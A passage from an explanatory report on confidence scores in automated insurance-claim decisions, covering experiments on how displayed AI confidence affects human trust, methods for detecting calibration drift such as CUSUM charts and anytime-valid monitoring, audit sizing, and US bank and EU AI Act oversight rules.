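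The models' confidence, measured from token probabilities, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations separated them with an AUROC of about 0.60, only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made this worse. In a second experiment, long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Yet AUROC was lower with long explanations (0.54) than with the single sentence (0.57). A long, fluent summary could likewise make a handler trust a wrong date.

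Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") follows the model's confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

Expressions of doubt can also change behaviour when they don't indicate whether an answer is correct. Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight wrong. In two groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of doubt.

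| Group | Agreed with the system | Correct overall | Correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

People answered significantly more accurately when the system expressed doubt in the first person, but they were also less willing to use it. Doubt worded impersonally did not significantly affect accuracy. No group that saw AI answers did better than the group that saw none, which is unsurprising because the system was wrong half the time.

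Adding doubt at random would do harm in a more accurate system. In the impersonal group, a doubtful opening raised participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the system was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the system was right. If these effects held for a system that is right 95% of the time, random doubt would lower overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why an office should express doubt only where a calibrated score is low.

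### When a score changes trust but not decisions

In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, better wording improved participants' judgments of the model but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

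Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had found the same pattern with a classical model. Their 72 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and some saw how many times out of ten the model would be right about such a case. Those who saw this figure relied on the model more when its confidence was high, as they should, but their decisions were no more accurate than the other participants'. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better decisions also require people to know something that the model doesn't.

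In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, none of three ways of showing a model's confidence reliably improved accuracy. The 192 participants, who were not medical experts, answered eight medical questions with a model that was wrong on four. Some saw one score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some highlighting on individual words. Highlighted words made people agree with the model more often, and scores for each step made them check other sources less often. The displays differed in design and source of confidence as well as level of detail, so detail alone may not explain the differences.

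People's confidence in their own decisions is a poor measure of success. In the experiments in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that a model had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw its answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, but their confidence rose.

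Other experiments found that confidence scores help. Kim and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which showing a model's numerical confidence improved performance on question answering and on judging the sentiment of texts. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study by Tschandl and others in which assistance with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses. In the paper's own experiment, however, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer.

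An office should not show handlers inflated confidence scores, although these might improve decisions if people trust good advice too little. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people's final decisions were more accurate when an AI appeared more confident than it was. But inflated scores would also make handlers trust wrong outputs more, and the scores would no longer match the reliability table. The same paper describes research in which a model's overall accuracy affected trust more than its confidence in each case, so showing handlers its actual record may be a better way to encourage them to use the model.

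Unlike most of these participants, a handler can check the letter. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged whether AI answers about articles were correct. Those with the full document were right 85.7% of the time, those with selected passages 83.1%, and those with help from a language model 80.8%. The differences were not statistically significant, but all three groups were right about most answers. The screen should therefore show the relevant line of the letter next to the extracted date.

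### Experiments with professional reviewers

Experts can use knowledge that a model lacks, but a confidence score doesn't protect them from the model's confident errors. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with a model's help. Uncertainty scores alone were not enough to counter wrong predictions with low uncertainty. Adding explanations of the uncertainty made the experts more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones with high uncertainty, but the effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The study had only five experts and nine questions, so its findings are tentative and should be tested in a larger trial.

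Several medical studies measured reviewers' confidence without testing whether showing them the model's confidence helps. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians were significantly more confident with the AI's help, but not significantly more accurate in their diagnoses. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed 2,230 mammogram readings after seeing an AI's result. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but changed the classification in only 9.7%. A second look might have raised their confidence even without AI.

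Wrong advice can make people much less accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. An office could test its own handlers by adding letters with dates known to be wrong to their normal work.

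Larger field experiments tested the effect of predictions rather than confidence scores, and their results differ. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw each applicant's predicted chance of admission as a band from 1 to 10, produced by one of two similarly accurate models chosen at random. The two models gave different bands to more than 70% of applicants, but showing officers the more favourable band did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no decision depended on the band alone.

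In *Better Together?* (2025), a randomized experiment in child protection, an algorithm did affect decisions. It made workers less likely to investigate Black children, particularly those it scored as low risk. The workers prevented some of the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income households that the algorithm would have caused. Neither experiment shows whether a handler would make better use of a confidence score, so the office has to compare the accuracy of reviews with and without one.

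Fraud scores need their own test because a high score amounts to an accusation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested how people respond to an AI's verdicts on whether statements were truthful, with five levels of confidence from "indecisive" to "very confident". Participants wrongly rejected confident verdicts that a statement was deceptive. An investigator might likewise resist a high fraud score but readily accept a date with a high confidence score.

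### What a claimant can use

The claimant with the burst pipe should learn that the claim was refused because the office recorded 28 April as the date of loss and the policy covers only damage after it began on 1 May. The claimant should also learn that software first read the letter and that a handler corrected the date. Whatever explanation the law requires, these details let the claimant check the decision and challenge it, for instance with proof that the policy began earlier.

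The score of 0.90 describes how often dates with that score were right in other people's letters, so it gives the claimant nothing to challenge. It is also not the reason for the refusal. The claim would have failed for the same reason if the model had read the date correctly with a confidence of 0.60, or if a handler had entered it by hand.

A fraud score is not a reason either, even when it is high and well calibrated. Of 100 claimants with a score of 0.95, about five are honest, and the score gives those five no way to show it. Under the earlier cost calculation, the office could refuse such claims without investigating, but it could then tell the claimants only that their claims resembled fraudulent ones. An investigation would give them specific findings to answer.

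A score can explain how the office handled a claim, such as why it went to an investigator or took longer than usual. If error rates are published, a claimant whose handwritten letter was processed without review could point to the 9% error rate for such letters and ask a handler to read the letter.

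## How is calibration drift detected, and what should follow?

In the invented example of the claims office, the recorded test results come from letters received in February and claims from 2025. They can become a poor guide to new cases through drift, which is any change after deployment in the inputs, the outcomes or the system that makes earlier test results unreliable. Calibration drift is drift that makes confidence scores stop matching actual accuracy.

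### Changes in inputs, base rates and correct answers

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical systems degrade, distinguishes three kinds of change. In its notation, $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the outcome.

The distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, can change while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. In the earlier example of dates with a score of 0.70, the model was right on 90% of typed letters and 40% of handwritten ones. If the handwritten share rises from 40% to 60%, accuracy at that score falls from 70% to 60%, although the model's accuracy on each kind of letter is unchanged.

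The base rate $P(Y)$ can change while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Suppose fraud rises from 2% to 4% of claims, but fraudulent and honest claims each look the same as before. The odds of fraud roughly double for every claim, so a score of 0.08 should now be 0.15.

The relation between input and outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$, can also change. For example, the insurer might change the definition of the date of loss from the day the damage happened to the day the claimant discovered it. A letter that gives both days would then have a different correct answer, but with the old prompt the model will still extract the day the damage happened, with the same confidence as before.

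A model's calibration can worsen while its ability to rank cases by risk holds steady. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study in which this happened to seven models that predict kidney injury. An office that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem.

Calibration drift doesn't always grow steadily with time either. Contrary to its hypothesis, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that calibration error did not increase with the gap between training and testing in three classical models that predict clicks on advertisements. In one test, all three models predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the fourth. Recalibrating once a year therefore cannot replace monitoring.

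### What causes drift in each component

A rules engine drifts when the law or policy changes but its rules aren't updated. Suppose a new law extends the grace period for missed payments from 30 days to 45. From the day the law takes effect, the engine wrongly rejects every claim between day 31 and day 45. The office can find this problem by reading the law, so it shouldn't wait for the errors to show up in statistics. It should record which law or policy clause each rule implements and assign someone to watch for amendments.

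A classical model drifts mainly because the population changes. The insurer may start selling to landlords, or a flood may bring thousands of claims unlike those in the training data. Fraudsters also adapt. If a repairer's invoice used to be a sign that a claim was honest, they will learn to forge one.

A language model's calibration may also drift because the provider updates the model, staff edit the prompt, or the source documents change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that small choices, such as the wording of a prompt or the choice of model, could shift the results of labelling texts by 12 to 85 percentage points. Such changes can affect confidence separately from answers. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models by putting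 short remarks before the questions. Praise raised stated confidence most, but criticism and irrelevant sentences raised it too.

Many programs automatically insert the current date into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text, so the prompt changes without anyone editing it. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that evaluation results varied when researchers changed only this date.

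Changes to the input documents can affect both accuracy and calibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a model that chooses among fixed options. Converting the texts to capital letters lowered its accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A new scanner or web form could change the office's letters in ways that have a similar effect.

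Ordinary software can also corrupt confidence scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that gave a confidence of 1.0 to every label it read from older files.

### Late and missing labels

To measure calibration drift, the office needs correctness labels for recent cases. Fraud labels take months to arrive, so they always describe the past.

Using only the labels that have arrived so far can also mislead. If the office closes honest claims within two weeks but takes four months to prove fraud, the latest claims will seem almost free of fraud. The office should compare claims at the same age, such as May's and June's, each four months after they arrived.

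A worse problem arises if handlers review only low-confidence cases. Suppose an update raises the model's confidence above the threshold for 200 of the previously reviewed letters among the 2,000 in the earlier reliability table. Handlers would no longer review those 200 letters, 40 of which have wrong dates.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates among reviewed letters | 151 of 1,000 (15.1%) | 111 of 800 (13.9%) |
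| Wrong dates among automated letters | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 58 of 1,200 (4.8%) |

Handlers would see slightly fewer errors than before, while the error rate among automated letters rose well above the 3% limit. Only a random audit of automated cases can reveal this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise recommends that people review ordinary cases as well as flagged and borderline ones, because two automated components can make the same mistake without triggering a flag.

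The size of the audit depends on the change that the office wants to detect. To detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, it needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05} + 0.84\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10}}{0.95 - 0.90}\right)^2 \approx 185$$

audited cases. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. At 20 audits a day, this takes nearly two working weeks. Smaller changes take longer to detect. A fall from 98% to 96%, which would make automation unprofitable under the earlier costs, requires about 480 cases.

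### CUSUM charts for calibration

An office that tested calibration every day at the 5% level would expect 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 false alarms a year, even if nothing changed. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A single day's audit is also too small to reveal a modest change, so a good method has to add up evidence over time.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, does this. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, first released in October 2025, adapted it to calibration. Their method needs only scores and outcomes, so it works for models that an office can't inspect:

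1. Recalibrate the scores, so that monitoring starts from a calibrated system.
2. Choose the smallest drift worth detecting quickly, as a shift or stretch of the log-odds. Platt scaling uses the same two adjustments. The office might choose a halving of the odds that a date is correct.
3. For each labelled case, calculate how much better the drifted score $g$ predicts the outcome than the original score $p$:

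$$W_t = \ln\frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid g)}{P(\text{outcome} \mid p)}.$$

4. Add this to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t).$$

5. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. To set the limit, simulate thousands of outcomes from the original scores and find a total that a calibrated system would rarely exceed.

Suppose a date has a score of 0.95. Halving the odds gives a drifted score of 0.905. If the date is wrong, the total rises by ln(0.095/0.05) = 0.64. If it is right, the total falls by 0.05. One wrong date therefore cancels about 13 correct ones, and the total tends to rise when more than about 7% of such dates are wrong. The total is not allowed to fall below zero, because a long run of correct dates could otherwise push it so low that a later alarm would be delayed.

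Franck and colleagues simulated charts with a false alarm risk of 0.5% at each time point. Calibrated systems ran for 205 to 234 time points on average before a false alarm, close to the theoretical 200. When the odds doubled or halved, or the log-odds were twice or half as spread out, the alarm came after 14 to 43 time points on average.

The office should expect longer delays than in the simulation, where scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the odds halve, a date scored at 0.95 provides on average only about 30% as much evidence as one scored at 0.5. At one false alarm every 200 cases, an office that audits 20 letters a day would get one about every ten days, which is too many. A stricter limit would make false alarms rarer but increase the delay.

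They also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguished vehicles from animals in photographs. The network's training and recalibration data contained no birds or aeroplanes. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 images. From image 3,501, half of the images showed birds or aeroplanes, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. Detection would probably have taken longer if birds and aeroplanes had appeared only occasionally.

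The choice of drift in step 2 can determine whether a chart detects a change. Franck and colleagues ran four charts on these images, two for shifts up or down and two for log-odds that become more or less spread out. Only two detected the change. An office that doesn't know which kind of drift to expect should run all four, with stricter limits to keep the combined number of false alarms low.

### Monitoring with a lifetime limit on false alarms

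A CUSUM chart limits how often false alarms occur, so it will eventually give one if it runs long enough. Anytime-valid monitoring instead limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm, however long it runs and however often someone checks it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, March 2026) describes one such method, PITMonitor.

It is easiest to follow for a forecast of a continuous quantity. Suppose another model in the invented office forecasts repair costs as a range of possible values with probabilities:

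1. When the actual cost is known, find the probability that the forecast gave to a cost no higher than that. If the forecast gave a 70% chance of a cost up to €2,000 and the repair cost exactly €2,000, the value is 0.70.
2. Rank this value among all values so far and convert the rank to a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Bet on where the next rank will fall, based on where earlier ones fell. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, so each euro staked returns one euro on average. If new values cluster at one end, the bets start to win.
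4. Multiply the returns $e_t$ over time. Because the date of a change is unknown, spread one euro over all possible starting times, with a share of $w_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ for time $t$. The total winnings are then

$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

5. Raise an alarm when the winnings reach €20.

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 is at most 1 in 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the monitor's whole life, rather than 5% each day.

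Farran tested the method on 10,000 simulated data streams, with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The table compares the method with ADWIN, an established drift detector that adjusts how much recent data it uses.

| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms before the change | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Changes detected | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Average delay, sudden change | 77 cases | 27 cases |
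| Average delay, gradual change | 189 cases | 27 cases |
| Average delay, change that spreads in stages | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

ADWIN did better on every measure in this test, but it has no guarantee for monitoring that continues indefinitely. Four of the other six detectors gave false alarms in more than 90% of the streams. One of these four, Page-Hinkley, is a form of CUSUM, and Farran ran it with the software's default settings. Its false alarms are a strong reason to set a CUSUM limit by simulation, as Franck and colleagues do, instead of accepting a default.

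PITMonitor detects changes, so it will miss scores that were wrong from the start, and it can raise an alarm when calibration improves. It also reacts more slowly after a long stable period. Its guarantee assumes that cases are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, so ordinary seasonal differences, such as winter storms, could cause extra false alarms.

A CUSUM chart suits the office better for dates, because the office knows how large a drop in accuracy would make automation no longer worthwhile. Anytime-valid monitoring makes more sense where every alarm stops an expensive process and a slower response is acceptable.

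### Detecting deterioration without labels

Both methods need outcomes, but when these arrive late, an office can watch the scores for signs of drift. If the share of letters above the threshold jumps from 50% to 60% overnight, something has changed, although it may be harmless. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends also tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones, because alarms for technical errors are not triggered when a model keeps working but its answers change.

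Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Their method, D3M, relies on disagreement between models that all fit the training data:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one.
2. Draw many sets of familiar cases that the network did not train on. For each set, sample alternative models and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main model's answers.
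3. Do the same with new, unlabelled cases, and raise an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar sets.

In the claims office, plausible fraud models might agree about burst pipes but disagree about drone damage, because the training data contained no drones.

With 50 new cases, D3M detected deterioration 69% of the time on heart disease records, 74% on photographs and 99% on microscope images of tissue. With 10 cases, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. Results for heart disease varied widely between runs. On hospital data from after 2018, where the model's accuracy had barely changed, D3M gave few false alarms.

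D3M's theory assumes that the correct answer for a given input doesn't change. D3M could not detect the new definition of "date of loss", because the letters would look the same and the models would agree as much as before. For the same reason, it would miss a rise in fraud among claims that look like earlier honest ones. It may also fail if the main model is poor, because the alternative models then disagree so much on familiar cases that new disagreement doesn't stand out. D3M is designed to detect falling accuracy, so scores can lose calibration without triggering it. An office can use D3M to decide when to audit more cases, but not to replace the audit.

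The method also requires control over the network's last layer, which rules out language models that an office reaches over the internet.

### Has the language model changed?

Providers often offer pinned versions, which are names that are supposed to always refer to the same model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out that customers have no practical way to check that the model hasn't changed. They monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. Each request contained only the letter "x", and they compared the probabilities of the first output token over time.

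Monitoring detected 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, but they were observed for only 6.9 endpoint-years, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one change per endpoint every two or three years. Two providers declined to give details of suspected changes, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

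In tests, the method could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, the method works only if the provider returns token probabilities, and it doesn't show whether a change affects the office's dates or confidence scores.

Calibration does not consistently improve or worsen from one model version to the next. Zhang and colleagues measured the stated confidence of successive open models on eight sets of questions.

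| Update | ECE before | ECE after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 0.197 | 0.234 | 0.058 |
| Mistral v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.258 | 0.204 | 0.011 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 0.204 | 0.209 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 0.144 | 0.151 | 0.261 |

Only the second update made a statistically significant difference, and it was an improvement. Even an improvement can cause problems, because a recalibration function that lowers the old model's inflated scores will make a better calibrated model underconfident. ECE can also stay stable while the scores change in ways that matter. Between the 14-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the standard deviation of stated confidence fell from 1.23 to 0.71 on a scale of 0 to 10. When scores are closer together, it is harder to separate cases with a threshold.

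Offices can't look up such effects for most commercial models, because developers' release reports leave out calibration, as noted earlier.

### Fixed audit sets

The office can run its own test of each new version before switching to it, using a saved set of labelled letters. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes an automatic gate that blocks an update until it passes such tests. The same gate should apply to prompt edits. Because a pinned model may also change, the office should repeat the test on a schedule, perhaps monthly.

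*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple first measure, the share of cases in which two versions $t$ and $t+1$ lead to different actions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = P\bigl(g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\bigr),$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the action that version $t$ leads to for letter $x$, such as automating it or sending it to a handler. If 30 of 500 letters change, $D$ is 0.06, and a handler can read those 30. The measure misses a letter that both versions automate with different dates, so the office also has to compare the dates with its labels and recalculate calibration and AUROC.

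Some differences are only random variation between runs. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later, but that figure alone doesn't show how many answers would have changed on the same day. The office should run the old version twice to measure this variation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) made this comparison for models that grade text. Verdicts changed more often between versions than between runs of the same version, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

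A moderate number of letters can be enough to track accuracy. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) used 200 fixed test items to estimate a changing agent's result on the full test, with an average error of about 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points. The agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day, so tracking accuracy after a major update might take more items. Checking calibration near a threshold also takes more letters, because only some of a sample of 200 will have scores in that range.

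A fixed set of cases shows whether the system has changed but not whether the letters have. *RADE* therefore recommends adding a set of fresh cases, which the office's random audit already provides.

### Monitoring by capability

A language model may do several jobs for the office, and each may produce too few errors to reveal a pattern. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (November 2025), Kellogg, Ye and colleagues propose grouping tasks by the capability they share, such as summarizing or extracting information. They argue that a classical model can be expected to degrade as the population it is used on moves away from its training data, whereas a language model was never trained for one task in one population. Its faults are more likely to appear in several tasks at once.

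In a hypothetical hospital, a model summarizes patients' stays, drafts consultation notes and writes discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each kind of document. The hospital has to pool these reports to see that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and it solves the problem by shortening the input.

Pooling makes sense for finding causes, but the paper doesn't test it on real data. It is less suitable for confidence scores, because a model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. Kellogg and colleagues also expect very high-risk uses to need separate monitoring. The claims office could pool error reports from letters, invoices and repair reports, but should measure calibration separately for each.

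### What to do after an alarm

The office should limit the damage without waiting to learn the cause. It can raise the threshold if recent audits show that dates scoring above the new threshold are still accurate enough. If the audits are too small to show this, or if incorrect dates have the highest scores, it should send the affected letters to handlers instead of automating them. If a rule is faulty, it should suspend the rule.

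The next step is to find the cause. Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating, because someone may have updated the model or a new kind of case may have appeared. Kellogg and colleagues add that an organization should decide in advance who will investigate. A useful first test is to run old letters through the current system and compare the results with the stored outputs. If they differ by more than random variation, the system has changed. If they match, the letters or the correct answers have probably changed.

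| Cause | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model update or prompt edit | Old letters give different outputs | Return to the earlier version, or recalibrate the new one |
| New mix of letters | Accuracy is stable within each kind of letter | Recalibrate on recent letters, separately by kind if there are enough |
| New base rate of fraud | The odds of fraud are wrong by a similar factor at every score | Shift the log-odds |
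| New definition of the correct answer | Handlers now label old letters differently | Rewrite the prompt or retrain the model, then recalibrate |
| Amended law or policy | The rule no longer matches the text | Rewrite the rule |

Returning to an earlier version of the model is usually the quickest repair, if the provider still offers it. Recalibration takes longer because it needs new labels. In the experiment with capital letters, the old recalibration function lowered the ECE from 0.260 to 0.169, and a function fitted on the altered texts lowered it to 0.116. Neither function could restore the accuracy lost when the texts changed. If accuracy or AUROC has fallen sharply, the office needs a better prompt, cleaner documents or another model.

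The office then has to retest the repaired system on letters it did not use for the repair. After the person responsible approves the change, the office can resume automation, starting with a small share of letters and a larger audit, and restart the CUSUM chart from zero.

The last step is to revisit decisions made before the alarm. If an update or a prompt edit caused the drift, the version numbers in the decision records identify the affected cases. Otherwise the office has to estimate when the drift began. PITMonitor's estimates were off by an average of 1.2 cases for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones, but by 1,839 for changes that spread in stages. If the drift may have spread in stages, the office should review cases from well before the estimated date.

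Suppose a prompt edit lowered the accuracy of automated dates from 98% to 95%, and the office noticed after 20 working days. At 500 automated letters a day, about 500 of the 10,000 letters sent would have wrong dates, instead of 200. At the earlier cost of €400 per error, each letter has an expected loss of €20, so rereading all of them at €12 each is worthwhile as long as the office can still correct the errors. Claims the office refused should come first, whatever the cost calculation shows. The office should not wait for those claimants to appeal, because many people who receive a wrong decision never do, as happened in Robodebt.

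## Who must oversee confidence scores, and what do laws and supervisors ask?

Thresholds, audits and alarms protect claimants only if specific people are responsible for them. This section starts with US bank supervision because its guidance treats rules engines, classical models and language models differently.

### US guidance on bank models

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the guidance on models that US banks had followed since 2011. The new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC, which supervises national banks, presents it to them in *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13.

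The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. If the invented claims office belonged to a bank, the guidance would cover its fraud model but not its rules engine, because the definition excludes deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance would not cover the language model that reads the letters. The bank has to determine the controls for anything excluded through its own risk management.

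The boundaries are not always clear. A rule that refuses every claim with a fraud score above 0.94 is deterministic, but its threshold comes from a statistical model. A model that reads a letter and picks from a fixed list without generating text, like the Beveridge models described earlier, might also count as non-generative AI and so be covered.

For covered models, the guidance describes three practices that are relevant to confidence scores. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. If the deviations are large or persistent, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Effective challenge is critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made.

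The agencies also want banks to assess models together, since several may depend on the same data or on each other. In the invented office, this would mean checking how the language model misreading a date affects the fraud score. But the guidance covers only one of the three components, so a bank could follow it without ever examining how a misread date leads to a wrong refusal.

The guidance is not enforceable, and the Federal Reserve states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

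Commentators disagree about what the exclusion of generative AI means. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes the exclusion to the speed of change and argues that banks must still govern these tools. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* approves of dropping a framework that didn't fit, but warns that replacing it with nothing is risky because examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its language models. The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but do not appear to have published it as of early December 2026.

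### The OCC's framework for examiners

By June 2026, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

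On November 4, the OCC announced a framework for its own examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", after an executive order of that autumn. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

It ranks uses by the consequences of a failure, the power given to the system and the degree of human oversight, and gives little weight to how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Examiners could therefore look closely at a rules engine that the April guidance does not cover.

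Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework's two forms of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system while it runs and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. In the invented office, a handler who checks a date before it reaches the rules engine is in the loop. A supervisor who follows the day's audit results is on the loop if they can switch automation off.

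According to the law firm's summary, a bank may also base its monitoring metrics, thresholds and escalation steps on the possible harm, and may watch for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as for average performance. It may match the rigour, frequency and independence of testing to the importance of the use. Before deployment, it may write down which circumstances require human review or suspension.

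Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Even so, a bank that knows what its examiner may ask will probably prepare an answer.

US lenders do have one binding duty that affects scores. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require them to give people the specific and accurate principal reasons for refusing credit or charging more, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026). Quoting a confidence score does not meet this duty.

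### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, most of which are covered by the uses listed in Annex III. These include scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. The list does not include home insurance claims, and its entry on credit exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The invented office would therefore probably not be subject to these duties, but a bank that used the same methods to score loan applicants would be.

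A scheme like Robodebt might also escape them. Reclaiming benefits is on the list, but the Act applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Its recitals exclude software that merely carries out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's averaging.

For systems that are covered, the Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it:

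- Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers how accurate the system is, by which metrics, and what could change this. Where appropriate, the provider must also report performance for particular groups and explain how to interpret the output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system.
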